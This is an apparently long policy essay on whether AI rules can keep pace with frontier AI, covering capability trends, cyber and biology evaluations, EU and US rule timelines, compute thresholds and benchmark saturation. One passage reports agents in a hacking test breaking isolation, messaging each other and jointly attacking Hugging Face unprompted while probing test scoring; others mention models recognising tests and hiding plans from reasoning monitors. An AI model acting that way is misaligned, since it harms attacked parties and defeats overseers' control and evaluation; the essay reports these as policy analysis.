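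A gate can keep up with AI only if its tests are kept up to date. A model with a new and dangerous ability could pass an old test, which would give people false confidence. Supporters can reply that a developer should have to make a full safety case rather than pass a fixed list of tests, so that any gap in the evidence counts against it. That helps with gaps that reviewers notice, but they may miss some. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

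Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who would go further than Amodei, doubts that the tests would stop anyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that the major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them, but don't have to act on bad results. He also thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law without being candid. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeping another for its real decisions. The evaluators inside the companies could check for this, but he reports that they have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

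A demanding gate would become a moratorium on new models if no developer could show that its model was safe enough. A limit of one catastrophe in a million years would probably have this effect, because nobody could produce the evidence that a model met it. A required strength for safeguards might let some models through. People who think the danger is extreme would accept a moratorium, and could fairly say that a developer with no evidence of safety should not proceed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

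Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined. The answer matters for the design of a gate. If Amodei's main concern is China, an international gate could be very strict. But if he thinks a full pause would be wrong even with every relevant country taking part, he would have to accept some models that nobody has proved safe.

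### If others do not stop

Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that American lead. The extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Belfield would go further and let countries import such chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, which would leave more time for development to wait for the standard.

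Rivals at home may not wait either. Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. A voluntary agreement among companies could also violate competition law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls. AI companies would be delaying dangerous products instead of safer ones, but rivals would still be agreeing to hold back. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

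President Trump has refused to back a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Beijing rejected the idea too. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" and that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold China back. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to each company only if the least careful one would also delay.

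Other critics suspect Amodei's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his earlier call for mandatory tests would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. Hot Air claims that the outside evaluators would come from a small movement with close financial and personal ties to the company. Requiring approval before release could favour the leaders, who could keep selling models already released while smaller rivals waited. A legislature could reduce that advantage by applying the same test to existing models and having the government choose the evaluators.

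Such a law may have a better chance in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could pass one but that the White House might resist it.

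## How fast the AI target moves, and which parts of it move

Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, while a standard modelled on the 1970 car law would give developers about five years to comply. Some parts of AI would change much more than others in that time. The length of task models can handle doubles within months, but the disasters lawmakers want to prevent have hardly changed since they began writing bills about advanced AI.

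### General capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then has the model attempt them. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find the length at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, even if the model needs only minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks and also gives the length for an 80 percent success rate.

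METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used METR's 80 percent horizons to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two recent estimates cover different models, periods and success rates, but both are well under seven months.

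Models improve much more slowly when they cannot write out their reasoning. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes when it works this way. The length of question that frontier models can handle without written reasoning has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The slower rate helps developers who monitor their models by reading the written reasoning, because a model that needs to write its reasoning down has more trouble hiding a complicated plan.

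A second measure covers more subjects. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from over three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

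The index and the time horizon broadly agree, although the index rises in a straight line and the time horizon keeps doubling. Epoch AI compares the index with the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. At recent rates, the index rises about five points in the time the horizon takes to double.

Neither measure shows how much better a model has become in absolute terms. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always stands for the same difference in temperature. One more point on a benchmark could be a trivial gain or a very important one. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three fewer than Claude Fable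 5.1.

### Progress inside the companies

Published data can also lag behind the companies' own models. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to researchers' use of AI, mainly as an assistant.

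The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot resolve the uncertainty, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

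If METR is right, a regulator that watches only released models will see steadier progress than is happening inside the laboratories. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. From public models alone, he says, one could still argue for that view. A standard that applied to models before their internal use would have to deal with the faster rate.

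### Dangerous capability

AISI measures hacking skill much as METR measures software work. It gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a system. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task each model could complete 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

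In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government also published. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. The two models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so it could no longer measure the limit of their abilities.

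AISI's estimate has other weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI set so that it could compare models over time, understates what the models can do. But the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

OpenAI instead sorts its models into levels of risk. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a "Critical" one could open new routes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it treated a new model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. If a legislature had passed a law in February with special duties for Critical models and given companies a year to prepare, the first such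 model would have arrived five months before those duties took effect.

These levels are OpenAI's own judgments, and one step between them is not enough to calculate a growth rate. The company has continued to treat the danger as real. In November it limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, that model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

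### The arithmetic of delay

If a quantity doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months to arrive, then by the time it does the quantity has grown by a factor of:

> 2^(*L*/*d*)

A quantity that doubles every four months grows 8-fold during a one-year delay and 512-fold in three years. Over the five years that Congress gave carmakers, it would grow nearly 33,000-fold.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years |
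|---|---|---|---|
| Task length without written reasoning | 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| Cyber task length, AISI's November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Cyber task length, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 200 times |
| Software task length, rounded from METR's 80 percent horizons | 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| Software task length, METR's January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 17 times | 5,000 times |

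Suppose a model can handle tasks that take an expert 16 hours, or two working days. After 512-fold growth in task length, its successors could handle tasks that take about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. A standard written for the first model would then apply to models with very different capabilities.

But the three-year figures are extrapolations, and nobody has tested a model on a task that would take an expert four years. A small error in the doubling time also produces a large error in the projection over a long delay. AISI's two estimates, made three months apart, imply 23-fold and 200-fold growth over the same three years. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

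Progress could slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, expected the fast pace to end in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been devoting a growing share of their computing budgets to reinforcement learning, and they could not keep increasing that share as quickly once it was sizable. Progress could also speed up if AI keeps accelerating research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, growth over a year would rise from 8-fold to 64-fold. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

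### Why risk grows at a different rate

The risk of a particular attack could stay low for years, rise suddenly and then level off, even while a model's horizon (the length of the tasks it can work on) doubles at a constant rate. A model that can work on tasks 512 times as long is therefore not 512 times as dangerous. Suppose breaking into a particular company takes an expert 40 hours. A model whose horizon grows from one hour to eight will still seldom manage the attack. If its horizon later grows from 20 hours to 80, the attack may become routine, and further growth adds little to the danger of this attack.

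The attack also has to work in the real world. AISI runs longer tests on simulated company networks, but nobody defends them and the model starts with access. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find and fix flaws like those in Firefox.

Test scores and real-world danger have diverged most clearly in biology. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed experts with doctorates on its biology questions, where the experts scored 38 percent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices in the laboratory, using a randomized trial of 153 people. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. They attempted a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet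 group.

The difference could easily have been due to chance, so it is not evidence that AI made people worse at the work. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling was plausible. The models dated from mid-2025, and the UK government, summarising AISI's research, said that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that they could not have done before. The trial therefore cannot show that today's models are harmless, but it does show that a regulator who had inferred the danger from written tests alone would probably have overestimated it.

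A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her organisation, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two were at the top of its index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says that the length of real tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them.

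Naam's evidence is a reason to doubt that AI will soon do years of research unaided. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only one success, while an employer needs work that is right nearly every time.

A company can also pass a warning level for capability before the risk becomes high. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI makes its progress twice as fast. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's later findings that Anthropic has also crossed the threshold for twofold acceleration, though the company had said only that it might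 do so imminently. Early warnings are meant to come before the danger, so a law that treated them as proof of high risk would impose its emergency measures too soon.

### The system around the model

People can make a model more capable without changing it, by giving it tools, letting it work for longer or running many copies together. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, 40 times the limit in its shorter tests, and thinks they would do even better with more. Small updates to a model can matter too. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not given a new name, completed a network attack that no model had managed before.

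Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays the company's account of an experiment in which one engineer asked the model to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, or helper agents, for eight days and produced a system that could start up and run on a laptop. This was a single demonstration by a company with a product to sell, but it suggests that a test of one agent may reveal little about what a large group can do.

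Falling prices make such groups affordable for more people. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By the company's own figures, the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Someone with a fixed budget could run about three times as many attempts as two months earlier.

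This part of the target has no agreed measure and no known doubling time. It can also change suddenly, when someone writes a better program for coordinating models that are already on sale. A standard that applies only when a developer trains or releases a model would not cover such a change.

### A new route to an old harm

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills. They found a way to exchange messages, and several hundred joined the attack without being told to. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

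Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might cheat on tests or escape from them. But a regulator could have used AISI's doubling times to predict only that models would become better hackers, not that the attackers would be agents in a test, that they would cooperate or that no person would have chosen the target.

The harm itself was familiar, as are most of the disasters covered by AI laws. SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, mainly covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure and serious crimes by models acting with little human oversight. California's SB 53, which became law a year later, covers similar dangers and adds models that escape their developers' control. SB 53 defines a catastrophe using the same casualty and damage figures as Anthropic's draft federal bill. Its damage threshold is $1 billion, twice the $500 million in SB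 1047.

Between the votes on SB 1047 in August 2024 and the release of GPT-6 Astra two years later, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130 to 166. Meanwhile, lawmakers adjusted some thresholds and wording but kept roughly the same list of catastrophes. They could still have overlooked one, and the list is stable partly because they copy from each other. Even so, it gives developers a fixed goal, much as cutting carbon monoxide did for carmakers.

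### Speed and predictability

If AI changes quickly but regularly, lawmakers can plan for it. They could schedule a harder hacking test every few months, much as Congress scheduled tighter limits for cars. If AI changes in kind, a schedule helps little because nobody knows which tests to put on it. Critics of binding rules and supporters of a gate both fear such a change, but the critics conclude that the rules should wait, while the supporters conclude that development should wait.

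Epoch AI's index offers a rough test of how regular AI progress is. Its current trend line uses leading reasoning models up to June 2026. Extending the line to 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a score of 165.3, and Lee reports that the model scored 166. Few technological forecasts are that accurate, but this one covered only three months and had a 90 percent range of about nine points, equal to more than seven months of progress.

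Extending the line for the older, non-reasoning models to the same day would have given a forecast of about 145. The error of 21 points is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Reasoning models had changed the rate of progress, and the change is hard to date even in hindsight. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it at April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The index has been predictable between changes in AI methods, but nobody has shown that they can predict the next change.

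The index also gave no warning of the attack on Hugging Face. The leading models released that July scored slightly below the trend line, so a regulator who relied on the index would have thought the month uneventful. Steady scores make it easier to set the difficulty of next year's tests for skills that testers already know about, but they do not reveal new ways of causing harm. If testers also miss one, regulators may learn of it only after an incident.

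## How long AI rules take to write and to revise

When an incident reveals a danger that nobody was testing for, a regulator needs either a rule that already covers it or a quick way to change one. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's public release and about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A group of small European technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

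### Eight timetables

For each rule, the table gives the rounded number of months from proposal to adoption, from adoption to binding force, and from adoption to first revision.

| Rule | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to binding force | Adoption to first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 38 (April 2021 to June 2024) | 8 for the first bans; 14 for general-purpose models, 26 before fines; 42 to 50 for high-risk systems | 25 (July 2026) |
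| EU Omnibus, which amended the AI Act | 8 (November 2025 to July 2026) | Under 1 | Too recent |
| EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act | 38 (May 2023 to July 2026) | 3 until it had legal effect (October 2026), though its use is voluntary | Too recent |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 9 (September 2024 to July 2025) | Voluntary | None by October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | About 36 is usual for ISO (published December 2023) | Voluntary | Review due by December 2028 |
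| California's SB 53 | 9 (January to September 2025) | 3 (January 2026) | None by November 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 9 (March to December 2025) | 12 (January 2027) | About 3 (early 2026) |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Months of internal debate (signed June 2026) | Binds agencies at once, but not developers | Too recent; a similar order lasted 15 |

Illinois passed SB 315, a third state law on frontier AI, within its 2025–2026 legislative session, so the law took less than two years to pass. It is too new to have a record of revision.

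The European Union took years to pass major AI legislation, and the US Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. But California and New York each took only about nine months. California's figure understates the time involved, because SB 53 followed SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took almost 20 months, which is still about half as long as the EU.

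The state laws were easier to write than the AI Act, which has 113 articles, covers everything from hiring software to toys, and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. SB 53 applies to a few large developers and lets them choose their own level of safety. A technology-forcing standard would have to set that level, which could make it much slower to write.

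Congress quickly set an emissions level for cars, and EPA converted it to grams per mile within months, but chemists already knew how to measure carbon monoxide. AI has few measurements that both developers and regulators accept. The European effort to write technical standards gives some idea of how long agreement can take.

### The standards that held up the AI Act

The AI Act sets broad duties for *high-risk systems*, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write through a joint committee called JTC 21. Companies don't have to use these standards, but if they do, the law presumes they have met the corresponding requirements.

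The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and wanted them by April 2025. The first, EN 18286, did not come out until July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work. It sets no numerical level of safety, yet writing it took as long as writing the Act. The Commission then had to check it against the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard.

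Other standards are further behind. The one on risk management was still a draft open for comment in May 2026. The logging standard, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, reached the comment stage that month, 15 months late, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The entry forecasts publication at the end of May 2027. If the Commission again needs three months, companies will have about three more before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached the comment stage more than eight months late and is forecast for publication in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development.

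CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work with an exceptional procedure, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that wins enough support at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but a standard can take effect with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

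The delay eventually led the Commission to propose the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. They took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. The amendments postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

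*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The European deadlines slipped because officials and standards committees had not finished explaining what companies had to do, whereas American deadlines in the 1970s slipped largely because carmakers said they could not meet them.

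The transition continues after the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the Act.

The postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, as planned, because developers could follow a code of practice instead of harmonised standards.

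### What the faster instruments give up

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in about nine months, after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. It came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's target date of 2 May. On 18 July, 15 days before the duties began, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported the Commission's accompanying guidelines, which were also weeks late.

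The code was quick to produce partly because signing it is voluntary. Soares reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, that Elon Musk's X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. Following the code helps a company show compliance, but it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Under the original Act, the Commission could have approved the code and given it general validity throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that a code with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval.

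A binding law still backs the code, and the Commission used that law soon after its powers began. In late August 2026 it sent questions about safety and security to AI companies, some of them Chinese, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Act can keep up because it covers a model's whole life cycle and a panel of 60 scientific experts advises on it. The questions are an early sign that she may be right about enforcement. They do not imply that any company broke the law or show that the Commission can change an outdated requirement.

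An American president can act faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, and the model's hacking ability helped reshape the Trump administration's approach to AI, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary review process. Under this process, developers would let the government examine qualifying models for up to 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

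According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for a review period of up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it on 21 May after the president worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. Twelve days later, he signed a version with a 30-day period. The White House did not have to publish the draft or answer comments on it, whereas an agency usually must do both when it writes a binding regulation.

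The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. The order also left agencies to define which models it covered and relied on their existing funds. The administration had separately taken mandatory action, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. But that decision covered one model, and other developers could not have planned for it as they could for a standard.

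Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which had some similar provisions, in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that he wants Congress to make the newer order's protections mandatory (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). A statute would be harder for the next president to remove, but Congress would have to pass it first.

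### A number from 2023

The compute thresholds show how one detail of a rule can become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators agreed on that number in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold was just low enough to include it.

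The American threshold, 10²⁶ operations, comes from Biden's order, which required developers to report on models trained with more computation than that. No known model had used that much at the time. California and New York later put the same threshold in their laws, where it remains although the order is no longer in effect.

In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10²⁵ operations as at the frontier and 10²⁶ as above it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ within months. This fits the growth in training computation. If the computation used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2024, it grows tenfold in 20 months. A threshold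 of 10²⁶ would then reach the same position less than two years after the European one.

As training computation grows, a threshold covers more models than intended, but reasoning models can cause it to cover too few. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. If it used 10,000 times as much computation on each answer, it might perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP while staying below both thresholds.

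Such a model would be expensive to run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that for a model trained as efficiently as possible:

> computation needed to run the model ∝ √(computation used to train it)

The square root appears because efficient training increases model size and data together, while the computation needed to run the model depends only on its size. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as Ord's smaller one, would therefore need about 32 times as much computation to produce the same amount of text. To match the larger model, the smaller one would need 10,000 times its usual computation, or roughly 300 times as much as the larger model uses. No company would run a popular chatbot that way, but someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software might think it worth the money.

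Ord adds that extra computation eventually stops helping unless researchers find ways to use it. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. But he thought OpenAI's deep research system, which used a reasoning model, might already outperform a system trained in the older way with 10²⁶ FLOP, even if its own training used less.

Developers can also use less compute for training itself through *model expansion*, which means enlarging an existing model instead of training a big one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos consider compute savings of 20 to 76 percent. With savings of 76 percent, a company could build the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, perhaps 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States, or 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious. The European thresholds would be a tenth as large.

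SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, so it includes the training that teaches a model to reason but not the computation the model then uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on that computation. Ord suggests keeping the high threshold for ordinary models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

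### Who could change the number, and who has

The EU has a fairly quick way to amend its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu copy) requires the Commission to change the number by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Once drafted, a new threshold could take effect in three to six months.

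The Commission had not used this power by the time the Omnibus passed. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Omnibus then amended dozens of articles, including Articles 50 and 56, but did not change the threshold in Article 51.

Revising the threshold is difficult partly because people who agree that it is outdated can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach the threshold, which may be a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi also mentions the conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable.

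Europe has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as those above, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be classified that way. California's definition has no such exceptions. Only the legislature can change it, and the Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California had not changed its threshold by November 2026 either, though its law had been in force for less than a year.

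### Whether revision is quicker

Defenders of adaptive rules can reply that the first version of a law takes longer to write than later revisions. Legislators have to settle whom it covers, who enforces it and what the penalties are, and they can then change the details without settling all of this again. The AI Act seems to support this. The Omnibus that amended it took eight months, about a fifth as long as the original. If the length of software tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, that length would grow about 700-fold in the time legislators took to write the Act, but only about fourfold in the time they took to amend it.

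However, the Omnibus mainly postponed duties. Legislators could do that without agreeing on a test or a level of safety, and they had a strong reason to finish before August, when the duties would have begun without the standards. A revision that made a technical requirement stricter would have neither advantage.

New York's quick revision is weaker evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to amend it, and early the next year they passed the amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. These amendments were the last stage of the original negotiation, so we can infer little from them about how soon New York could respond to a new danger.

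Trump revoked Biden's executive order in a day but did not sign its replacement, Executive Order 14409, until more than 16 months later.

The Omnibus did make the AI Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after adoption. It also covers systems meant for other purposes if they can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, which the Omnibus ties to state-of-the-art measures. Legislators could add this ban quickly because the harm was already visible and few people would defend it. They may find it harder to agree on a stricter test for models that might help someone build a weapon.

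The durations in the table's last column also make revision look quicker than it is, because they cover only revised rules. They leave out outdated thresholds that nobody has changed, however long those have been in force. EN 18286 should soon provide a fairer test, because CEN and CENELEC promised to start work on a second version immediately after publication and to address in it the comments left over from the first.

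## Whether a safety test stays valid as models change

A quick procedure for revising a rule is useful only if somebody notices that the rule needs revising. In a performance-based standard, the test often fails first. If it no longer measures what it did when lawmakers adopted it, developers are complying with a different rule, even if the wording has stayed the same for years.

Some tests stop being useful because models reach the top score, and others because researchers find mistakes in them. Results can also depend on how testers ran or scored the test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Much of the evidence comes from tests of mathematics and programming, which researchers have examined more openly than tests of dangerous skills. A test of hacking ability written into law would have the same weaknesses, because testers would build it in a similar way.

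### Scores that reach the ceiling

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the record as 13 percent after tests of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model. The record later rose to 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent for that model. Epoch AI had corrected the problems in the meantime, which probably explains part of the rise.

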